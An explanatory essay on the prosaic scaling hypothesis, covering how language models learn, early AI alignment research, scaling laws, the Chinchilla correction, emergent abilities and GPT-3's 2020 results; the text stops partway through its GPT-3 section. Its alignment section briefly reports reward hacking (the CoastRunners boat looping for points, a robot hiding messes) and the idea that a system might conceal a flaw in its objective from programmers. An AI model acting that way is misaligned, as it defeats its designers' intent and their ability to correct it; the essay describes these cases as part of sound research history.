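# The prosaic scaling hypothesis and the move into AI alignment research after GPT-3

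## Language models and the alignment field before GPT-3

The prosaic scaling hypothesis is the claim that existing machine-learning methods, given enough computing power and data, could produce transformative AI without a new theory of intelligence. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The word "prosaic" comes from the researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2016 used "prosaic AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system that can replicate human behaviour and that engineers could build without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. The hypothesis gained its first widely noticed support in May 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model about a hundred times larger than its predecessor. Some engineers and researchers then changed careers to work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people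 intend. The field was very small, and much of it had developed around the expectation that existing methods would not produce transformative AI.

### How a language model learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in those layers are its parameters, which start out more or less random. To train the network, engineers run an example through it, measure how wrong the output is with a single number called the loss, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. They repeat this procedure, called gradient descent, an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the rules the finished network follows, so its makers may know that it works without knowing how.

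In a language model the input is a stretch of text and the output is a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, describe the set-up for GPT-2, the model that came before GPT-3. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on all the tokens before it:

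p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token that it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of ten means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were picking among ten equally likely tokens. The method needs no human labelling because the right answer is the next token in the text, so almost any web page can be training material.

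GPT-2 and GPT-3 are both transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer's layers use an operation called attention, which lets the calculation for each token draw on every earlier token in the context, with weights that depend on the text. For example, the calculation for a pronoun at the end of a paragraph can use a name from the beginning. During training, transformers can also process all the positions in a passage at once, while older designs had to go word by word, and this made much larger training runs practical.

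Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Researchers measure it in operations or in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so increasing both tenfold requires roughly a hundred times the compute.

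### The alignment problem

Training pushes a system towards the target its designers wrote down, which may differ from what they wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the standard example, a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens any behaviour that earns a reward. The reward was the game's score, which players increase by hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the program circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared, while its boat caught fire and rammed other boats. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

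This is funny in a video game, but the worry is that greater ability makes it worse, since a system that is better at finding ways to score is also better at finding loopholes. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues add in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a system able to represent its programmers' beliefs would have an incentive to conceal a fault in its own objective, because the programmers would fix it if they knew. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), researchers at DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, state the general problem as a question: "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?"

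### The field from 2014 to 2019

In 2014 almost everyone working on this problem under the name of AI safety was at one of two places, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford worked mainly on broad strategic questions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, did mathematics. Together they spent $1.75 million that year.

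MIRI's programme concerned idealised agents, meaning perfect or near-perfect reasoners described on paper. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, use the history of computer chess to defend this choice. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, a search through the tree of all possible moves. Nobody could run the full search, but programmers could use the description to understand what their practical shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent description for general intelligence. One of their topics was logical uncertainty, or how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to prove. Another was how an agent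 can model a world that contains the agent itself, when the standard theory treats the two as separate.

A second programme began inside machine learning. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, with co-authors at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, set it out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They thought that talk of superintelligence invited speculation, and proposed studying accidents in terms of existing methods. Their running example was a fictional office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster (a negative side effect), or cover a mess so that it no longer sees it (reward hacking). Its owners cannot check every time it decides whether something is rubbish or a lost phone, so it has to behave well with only occasional supervision. It must also avoid dangerous experiments, such as putting a wet mop into an electrical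 socket. Habits it learned in the office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Amodei and colleagues' treatment of side effects is a fair example of the work. An obvious remedy is to penalize the robot for every change in the room, measured as the distance between the room's present state and its starting state. But a robot trained on that penalty would have reason to resist all change, including changes that people make. The designer can instead compare the room with how it would look had the robot done nothing. That is better, though "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues leave this as an open problem on which someone could start running experiments.

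OpenAI and DeepMind took up this second style. By 2017 Amodei and Christiano were both at OpenAI, and according to 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), they co-wrote a paper with DeepMind on learning from human preferences. In this method, people compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, and a network learns a reward from their choices. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a set of small test worlds, some of which gave the agent a visible reward and scored it separately on what the designers wanted. In these worlds, two standard learning algorithms learned to collect the reward quite well but did poorly on the separate score. The researchers had expected this, since neither algorithm had a mechanism for handling the difference between the two.

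A few dozen people did all of this work. For the end of 2016, AI Impacts gives seven research fellows at MIRI, the equivalent of three to four full-time researchers at DeepMind, and between 0.5 and 1.5 at OpenAI and Google Brain. The industry figures rest on conversations and hearsay. In the forum thread *How much funding and researchers were in AI and AI safety*, one participant said they had counted 37 safety researchers in September 2018, excluding MIRI's, and another 38 people who did some safety work part-time. A different participant guessed that 10,000 people were then working to make AI more capable, but would not have been surprised to be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Taken at face value, these numbers imply about one safety researcher for every two hundred people working on capabilities. Funding was growing faster than the number of researchers. *A genealogy of AI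 safety* records a $30 million grant to OpenAI from the foundation Open Philanthropy in March 2017, several times what the whole field had spent the year before.

The work also called for unusual training. Most of the 37 had a doctorate or the equivalent. Until 2018, MIRI knew how to speed up its research only with what its *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) calls a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". In the update, MIRI also sought software engineers, but for work in the programming language Haskell that relied on type theory and differed from most engineers' daily work. The laboratories offered a more ordinary route into the field. In the interview *Olsson and Ziegler ML engineering and safety*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours asked what fraction of software developers could move into machine-learning engineering. People were already discussing that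 move before GPT-3, though few posts were available.

### Why many researchers expected to need new ideas

Radford and colleagues described the machine learning systems of early 2019 as "narrow experts", brittle when the data or the task changed slightly. In the 2010s, training usually required a labelled dataset for each task, and a network typically needed hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well. If a generalist system learns from tasks as a network learns from examples, it might need hundreds or thousands of datasets, but the two most ambitious attempts had used 10 and 17. Radford and colleagues doubted that anyone could close this gap by brute force with the techniques then in use. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, went further in a 2018 paper, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, arguing that deep learning would need to be combined with other techniques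 to reach general intelligence.

In the alignment field, the same expectation appeared mostly as agnosticism about how advanced AI would be built. Soares and Fallenstein thought smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away and pointed out that no working design for it existed, so they chose problems that almost any advanced system would face. MIRI hedged in July 2016 by announcing a second agenda, on systems resembling current machine learning, and planned to give it about half of the institute's research time (*New paper*, 2016). Jessica Taylor, who led that work, listed among its assumptions that future AI would look like a more powerful version of present-day machine learning. In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, she said she was not confident that all her assumptions were true, but thought they were plausible enough to deserve attention.

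By 2018 MIRI's leaders thought that aligning a general AI would require new ideas, but unlike Marcus they did not claim that building one would. Evolution had produced human intelligence without any understanding of it, and they thought engineers might likewise reach general AI by gradient descent. They expected a system built on principles like today's to be too opaque to align, and were looking for a replacement for gradient descent itself. Christiano disagreed, and thought alignment research could start from existing methods. A sufficiently capable language model could refute Marcus's position but not MIRI's. Both positions, however, gave a programmer who was good with ordinary neural networks little reason to think those skills would help with alignment.

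### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) calls it a "direct scale-up" of the company's earlier model GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and data.

Web pages contain accidental demonstrations of many tasks. An English article may quote a French sentence and then translate it, and a model that has learned some translation will predict the English version better. Radford and colleagues conjectured that a large enough model would learn such tasks because doing so lowers its loss. They trained four models of different sizes and tested them with no further training. In one test, LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage that a person can complete only after reading at least 50 tokens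 of context. In another, it has to choose a noun missing from a children's book from ten options.

| Parameters | LAMBADA perplexity (lower is better) | LAMBADA accuracy | Missing noun, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 35.1 | 46.0% | 87.7% |
| 345 million | 15.6 | 55.5% | 92.4% |
| 762 million | 10.9 | 60.1% | 93.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 8.6 | 63.2% | 93.3% |
| Previous record | 99.8 | 59.2% | 85.7% |

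The largest model set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets, but the gains were uneven, and on the noun test the last doubling of size brought no improvement. On LAMBADA it remained far below people, who score above 95 per cent. GPT-2 also fell well short of specialised systems on translation, summarisation and question answering. OpenAI reports that the model wrote about fires burning under water, and that even on familiar subjects only about half of its samples were reasonable. But all four models were still improving when training stopped, and the company expected more compute and data to raise performance further.

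OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems*, was also an author of the GPT-2 paper, so some of the people at OpenAI who worried about advanced AI were also enlarging language models.

### Timeline, 2016 to 2021

- 2016: Amodei and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and MIRI announces its machine-learning agenda. Christiano introduces the term "prosaic AGI".
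- 2017: Google researchers introduce the transformer. OpenAI and DeepMind publish their joint work on learning from human preferences.
- November 2018: DeepMind researchers set out their reward-modelling agenda, and MIRI announces its search for an alternative to gradient descent.
- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2.
- January 2020: OpenAI researchers publish scaling laws, formulas that relate a language model's loss to its size, data and training compute.
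- May 2020: OpenAI publishes GPT-3.
- 2021: Former OpenAI employees, Amodei among them, found Anthropic. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) dates two other alignment organisations, Redwood Research and Christiano's Alignment Research Center, to the same year.

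## The argument that scale alone could be enough

The case for prosaic AGI that spread after GPT-3 fits into three premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model's loss falls in a regular way as its size, training data and compute grow. Researchers had measured this, over a limited range.
2. On varied enough text, a model can reach a low loss only by acquiring real abilities, such as doing arithmetic or keeping track of who is alive in a story. This was a conjecture with some evidence behind it.
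3. Companies or governments can afford the scale at which those abilities become general. This was a guess, since nobody knew what scale that would be.
4. Therefore engineers can build transformative AI without a new paradigm.

By itself, the claim about loss is the weak scaling hypothesis. The strong scaling hypothesis, which needs all three premises, is that scaling a known architecture is enough to produce general and eventually transformative abilities. A person can accept the weak hypothesis and reject the strong one if they think, for example, that larger models will absorb more facts but never learn to reason. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) draw roughly the same distinction.

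The best-known defence of the strong hypothesis is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous independent writer Gwern Branwen. (Branwen uses "weak scaling hypothesis" differently, for DeepMind's supposed view that researchers must still invent the right algorithm for each part of the mind.) Even Branwen thought predicting text was a big part of intelligence but not all of it, and he expected later systems to combine models like GPT-3 with reinforcement learning.

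### Moravec, Sutton and OpenAI

The oldest part of the argument concerns computing power. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that AI research had "marked time" for thirty of its first fifty years because its machines were too weak. As Branwen recounts, Moravec expected a computer costing about $1,000 to reach the level of a lizard or a mouse in the 2010s and to rival a human in the 2020s. His forecast was about hardware and did not specify what program the hardware should run.

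Richard Sutton, a reinforcement-learning researcher, made a historical argument in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". According to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's summary, he reviewed seventy years of AI and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Programs that relied on human knowledge of the task did well at first, then lost to general search and learning methods that could use more compute. Each of these cases is a single task with a clear measure of success, so the history is good evidence that general methods win on a given task, but weaker evidence that one such method will produce general intelligence.

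At OpenAI, the idea became a research strategy. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist, believed that the ingredients for powerful neural networks already existed, but that people lacked the conviction to combine them with enough data and compute. Branwen counts Dario Amodei as another believer. Amodei guided the project that measured the scaling laws, and Paul Christiano and Chris Olah commented on it before publication, so all three knew about the evidence early.

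### The scaling laws

Four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported how a transformer's loss depends on its scale. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They fitted three formulas:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

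L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and C the training compute in petaflop/s-days. The formula for parameters applies when data is ample and training is long, the formula for data when the model is large enough, and the formula for compute when the developer splits the budget optimally between model size and data.

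All three are power laws, so multiplying the input by a given factor always changes the loss by the same proportion. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5 per cent, whether the model grows from one million to two million or from one billion to two billion. The relation is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. For compute, the line held across eight orders of magnitude, with no sign of bending for the largest models.

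GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Since 117^−0.076 is about 0.70, the formula predicts a loss 30 per cent lower. For the actual model sizes, the predicted loss falls from 2.30 to 1.60, which takes the perplexity from about ten to about five. Halving the loss would take 2^(1/0.076), or about 9,000, times as many parameters, or about a million times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues therefore describe diminishing returns, and the argument for scale depends on small reductions in loss mattering a lot.

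They also found that the shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This was encouraging for anyone who thought existing designs were good enough, but the type of network still mattered. LSTMs, an older type, matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where more of the preceding text was useful.

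Kaplan and colleagues' formulas cannot hold for ever. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss, and only the loss above that floor (the reducible loss) can shrink. The formulas have no term for the floor, so the 30 per cent in the example is a cut in the whole loss. The formulas also conflict with one another at large scale. They put most new compute into larger models and increase the amount of text slowly, so the formula for compute eventually predicts a lower loss than the formula for data allows. The two curves cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, and Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to break down by that point. They warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the measured trend might have ended by the time a model used a few times as much compute.

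### The Chinchilla correction

The trend continued, but Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide compute between model size and data turned out to be wrong. For a tenfold increase in compute, they had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models at DeepMind and found that size and data should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each.

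Part of the error came from the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments that training makes to the parameters. Engineers lower it gradually over a run, and a run works best when the schedule ends with the training. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model and measured losses partway through. A model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than one trained on the same amount of data with a schedule of the right length, so training on less data looked less effective than it was. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters, and the best trade-off shifts somewhat as models grow.

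The new formula has an explicit floor:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is an estimate of the unpredictability of text. The next term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the last is the loss added by finite data. For Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, the terms are 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or 1.99. The limit on data added five times as much loss as the limit on parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues then spent about the same compute on Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla, and the same for an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's data.

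The decimals should be treated with some caution. The third of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods, which produced this formula, gave implausibly narrow error bars, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes them. All three methods nevertheless showed that size and data should grow at nearly the same rate, and Chinchilla was a direct test of this. It beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that runs from high-school to professional level, and did worse on four. Its average was 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.0. With only two large runs to compare, the test could not establish the exact shape of the curve.

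This was good news for the weak hypothesis, since the loss was still predictable and developers could now lower it more cheaply, but mixed news for the premise about affordability. Branwen put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, and thought that models with trillions of parameters would cost $10 million to $100 million at 2020 prices. That estimate fits a larger model trained on about as much text as GPT-3. By Hoffmann and colleagues' figures, a model with one trillion parameters should be trained on 21 trillion tokens, seventy times GPT-3's total, which would take about 400 times the compute and cost roughly $2 billion at GPT-3's cost per operation. A developer might get the same loss from a smaller model, but the supply of good text now constrained developers as much as money did.

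A common rule of thumb from this work is twenty training tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 used fewer than two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users may train a small model on far more text than this ratio suggests, because a small model is cheaper to run.

### Why a lower loss might require real abilities

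None of this shows that a model with a lower loss is more intelligent. Branwen argues for that step by considering what a model still has to learn at each stage of training. He measures loss in bits per character, and guessing at random among all possible bytes gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning that "e" is more common than "z" lowers it to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences have started to make sense. He puts the human figure at about 0.7. The errors between 2 bits and 0.7 are the difficult ones, such as a character who dies and then speaks ten sentences later, or ice cream that melts in a freezer.

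A network could in principle remove these errors by memorising its training text, and at first memorising is easier. Branwen's example is addition. A network can probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space it would need for a general procedure for adding, so memorising takes less space when the training data contain few sums. But the stored list grows with every new sum, while the procedure stays the same size, and there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers alone. Once the data are varied enough, a network of limited size does better by learning the procedure, and gradient descent will favour the procedure if it can find it.

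Branwen applies the same reasoning to few-shot learning, the ability to do a new task from a few examples in the prompt with no further training. Web text contains many small tasks that differ slightly from page to page. Learning each one separately is inefficient, so a large enough network may do better by learning a general way to pick up the pattern from context. He thought GPT-2 was too small or too briefly trained to do this, and that GPT-3 was not.

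This explains why a rule could win without establishing that it will. Branwen listed the ways it might fail: the useful signals might be so rare that training would need more text than exists, the network might use all its capacity on surface facts, or the architecture might be unable to represent the right procedure at any size. He said that the argument had always felt like a magic trick, and that seeing it work changed his mind. He knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively which abilities GPT-3 would have.

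Researchers have since found some procedures of this kind inside networks. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work in which a language model built an internal representation of an Othello board and used it to choose moves. They count this as partial support for what they call the compression hypothesis, the idea that a model predicts well by building a simulation of whatever produced its data. However, Othello is much simpler than the world that produced the internet. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also note that little work has tracked how such representations change during training.

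A broader test compares loss with ability directly. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, using the same text and architecture. They gave the models twelve tests in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or how much text they had seen. On eight of the tests, including general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily as loss fell. This supports the argument for scale, at least for models trained on the same data. However, the result is a correlation, and it covers only the abilities these tests measure.

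On the other four tests, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, when their scores began to climb. A researcher who had only the weaker models could have predicted the larger models' loss quite well without having any idea that they would pass exams.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes how a model's loss can fall predictably with scale while individual abilities improve abruptly. In the GPT-3 family, every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1 per cent of the time. The 13-billion model managed 8 per cent and the 175-billion model 80 per cent. Google's program-writing models improved very little as their size grew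 a hundredfold, then went from solving 6 per cent of problems to 13 per cent when it doubled. The paper compares loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to the weather on one day. Loss is averaged over an enormous number of predictions, so performance on any one task can change quickly without noticeably affecting it.

In one of Branwen's examples, a model guesses at random between "he" and "she" in a sentence about a woman called Janelle. Its loss is less than 0.02 bits per character higher than that of a model that always gets it right. Any reader would notice the difference, but it would barely show on a loss curve.

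Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They added that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. The scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and better data can lower it. Chinchilla, for instance, did well on MMLU with a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

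Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that much of the apparent suddenness of new abilities came from how researchers scored the models. Suppose a ten-token answer earns a mark only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises evenly from 50 to 65 to 80 to 95 per cent, and the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer goes from 0.1 to 1.3 to 11 to 60 per cent. The skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then jumps. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT models' arithmetic by the number of tokens that would have to change to correct each answer, the jump disappeared. They also produced artificial jumps in image models by choosing a harsh enough measure.

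Wei and colleagues had already noticed that, on six of their tasks, the loss on the correct answer was falling in small models whose scores had not changed. But they doubted that all-or-nothing marking fully explained the jumps in scores, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a model to get a long answer entirely right.

Du and colleagues tested this by replacing accuracy on two exams with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can rise by any small amount. This probability stayed at chance level until the loss reached the same threshold. The models did improve before the threshold on another continuous measure, the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth. Lower scores are better, and a model can lower its score just by becoming less confident. On a question with four options,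 a model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75, though neither does better than chance at picking the answer.

Later experiments on small models also suggest that some jumps in ability are real. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks that differed only in their random starting point and found that on some tasks the results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), models of different sizes acquired an ability in a toy task at about the same loss, as Du and colleagues' models had. These experiments show that abrupt learning can happen, but they used small systems and artificial tasks, so they don't establish how common it is in large models.

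On this evidence, the way tasks are scored explains much, but not all, of the sudden improvement on tasks like arithmetic. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, abilities improve smoothly and forecasters could extrapolate them with better measures, which would make the argument for scale easier to check. If they are wrong, larger models may gain abilities that nobody foresaw. Neither result would show that scaling stops working. Sudden abilities mainly make it harder to predict what the next model will do, which concerned people interested in safety.

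### Whether the strong hypothesis can fail

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that the strong hypothesis is not yet a scientific claim. They accept that the weak hypothesis can be tested, since a loss curve might not follow a power law, but they think few people would care about the curve if it had no connection with ability. They state the strong hypothesis as the claim that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. Because this doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when, any new skill counts in its favour, and a missing one can always be expected in the next model.

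The best reply is that the hypothesis does not depend on unpredictability. In Branwen's version, a known architecture will acquire the abilities if it is made large enough and trained on enough data. Learning to forecast each ability exactly would strengthen that claim. The claim also has implications for particular tests that could prove false. One such test is Word in Context, in which a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its makers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance. If PaLM and its successors had stayed at chance while their loss kept falling, that would have been evidence that a new idea was needed.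 Branwen also made at least one guess that could prove wrong, that models would master a common-sense test called WinoGrande by 10 trillion parameters.

This reply works only for people who name a budget. None of the GPT-3 models, even the largest, did better than chance on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, but someone who has named no budget can always say that the model was too small. Kaplan and colleagues' formulas don't help, because they contain no threshold for any ability. Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2 is the sort of number that would help, but it applies to one mixture of text and one way of dividing it into tokens. They also found it after training the models, so it doesn't show where the threshold for a harder task would be.

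Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also raise an objection about measurement. Psychologists trust intelligence tests partly because people who do well on one kind of question tend to do well on others. Language models do not show the same pattern of correlations, so a model's IQ score may not measure anything like human intelligence. The same could be true of other tests designed for people, in which case a high score would be weak evidence of general ability. This is a serious problem for claims about what a model understands, but less serious for claims about transformative AI, which depend on what work a system can do. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin themselves accept that cognitive ability ultimately shows in acting successfully and reliably.

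## What GPT-3 showed in 2020 and how it was received

On 28 May 2020, OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which tested whether a language model's ability to pick up new tasks improves with scale, as its loss does. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wanted to avoid fine-tuning, the further training of a model on thousands of labelled examples of one task, since a person usually needs only an instruction or a couple of examples. GPT-2 had also worked without fine-tuning, but it answered only 4 per cent of one set of factual questions correctly.

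### The experiment

OpenAI trained eight models, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. "GPT-3" usually refers to the largest, which had ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model that used all its parameters for every token. The architecture was largely GPT-2's, but attention in alternate layers covered only nearby tokens, which saves computation.

The researchers trained every model on 300 billion tokens. About 60 per cent came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from a more selective web collection, books and Wikipedia. Much of Common Crawl is junk, so they trained a classifier to recognise pages that resembled better sources. Filtering and removing duplicates cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. They also repeated the text they considered best. Training covered Wikipedia about three times, but less than half of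 the filtered web pages.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The largest model had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, took 268 petaflop/s-days.

Brown and colleagues tested each model in three ways. In a zero-shot test the prompt contains only an instruction, and in a one-shot test it also contains one worked example. In a few-shot test it contains as many examples as fit into the model's context of 2,048 tokens, usually between 10 and 100. A few-shot prompt might list several countries with their capitals and end with another country, whose capital the model has to supply. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, so nothing it learns from the examples carries over to the next prompt.

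OpenAI trained the eight GPT-3 models with the same design, on the same mixture of text and for the same number of tokens, so the differences in their performance come mainly from size and the compute that goes with it. A comparison with GPT-2 isolates the effect of size less well, because OpenAI had also changed the training data.

### Results by model size

The loss kept falling roughly as the scaling laws predicted, over a further hundredfold increase in compute. The table gives four of the other results. The first three columns of percentages show the models' few-shot accuracy. The last shows how often people correctly judged whether a person or the model had written a news article. Chance is 50 per cent, and a lower figure means more convincing text.

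| Parameters | Trivia questions | Two-digit addition | Removing symbols from a word | People judging news articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 76% |
| 350 million | 16.3% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 61% |
| 760 million | 26.5% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1% | 4.5% | 4.2% | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3% | 8.9% | 6.6% | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6% | 11.9% | 11.0% | 60% |
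| 13 billion | 57.5% | 55.5% | 27.3% | 55% |
| 175 billion | 71.2% | 100% | 67.2% | 52% |

GPT-3's trivia score beat the previous record of 68.0 per cent, held by a system that had been fine-tuned for the task and could search 21 million documents. GPT-3 answered without searching any. On two other sets of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 29.9 and 41.5 per cent, while fine-tuned systems scored 44.5 and 45.5.

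GPT-3's accuracy in arithmetic fell as the numbers grew longer, from 80 per cent on three-digit addition to about 25 per cent on four digits and 10 per cent or less on five. To check whether the model had memorised its answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found 17. The search covered only two ways of writing a sum, so it could have missed others. But the model's mistakes also looked like errors in calculation, such as failing to carry a one.

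In the news test, about 80 Americans per model read short articles under real headlines and said whether a person or a machine had written each one. They were right 86 per cent of the time about a deliberately bad model and 52 per cent of the time about GPT-3. Only 12 per cent recognised GPT-3's article on a split in the United Methodist Church as machine-written. In a second test, with articles of about 500 words, readers were again right about GPT-3 52 per cent of the time. Both samples were small, with 25 articles in the main test and 12 in the second. Brown and colleagues note that factual errors can give a machine-written article away, so a reader who checked the facts would probably have done better.

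### What GPT-3 could not do

GPT-3 did badly when it had to compare two pieces of text. On Word in Context it scored 49.4 per cent, no better than chance, even with 32 examples. On ANLI, a test of whether one passage implies another, all the smaller models scored about 33 per cent, which is chance, and GPT-3 reached 40 per cent on the hardest of three rounds. It got 46.8 per cent on reading-comprehension questions from high-school English exams, while the best fine-tuned system got 90.0. None of the models could reverse the letters of a word, perhaps because their input was divided into tokens that were often whole words, not into separate letters. GPT-3 also had trouble with questions like whether cheese melts in a fridge, and its longer texts sometimes repeated or contradicted themselves.

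A bug in preparing the data also makes some of the good scores doubtful. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove test questions from the training text, but the bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They rescored the model on questions that didn't overlap with the training text and found little change on most tests. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense on which GPT-3 had set a record, accuracy fell by three points, and they marked that result as possibly inflated. They left out several other tests because the training text contained nearly all of their material.

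Some of the limitations Brown and colleagues listed concern the method itself. GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, which may explain its trouble with comparisons. Its training gives every token equal weight, it has no experience of the physical world, and it needs far more text than a person reads in a lifetime. Although their paper did the most to popularise the scaling hypothesis, they expected scaling up pure text prediction to hit limits eventually, and thought developers would have to add something else, such as reinforcement learning, goals learned from people, or images.

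### Why few-shot learning was the surprise

GPT-3's benchmark scores alone were not very exciting. On SuperGLUE, a standard collection of eight language tests, it averaged 71.8, while the record was 89.0. BERT-Large, a Google model from 2018 with about one five-hundredth as many parameters, scored 69.0. But BERT-Large had been fine-tuned on 125,000 labelled examples from these tests, while GPT-3 was given 32 per test in its prompt.

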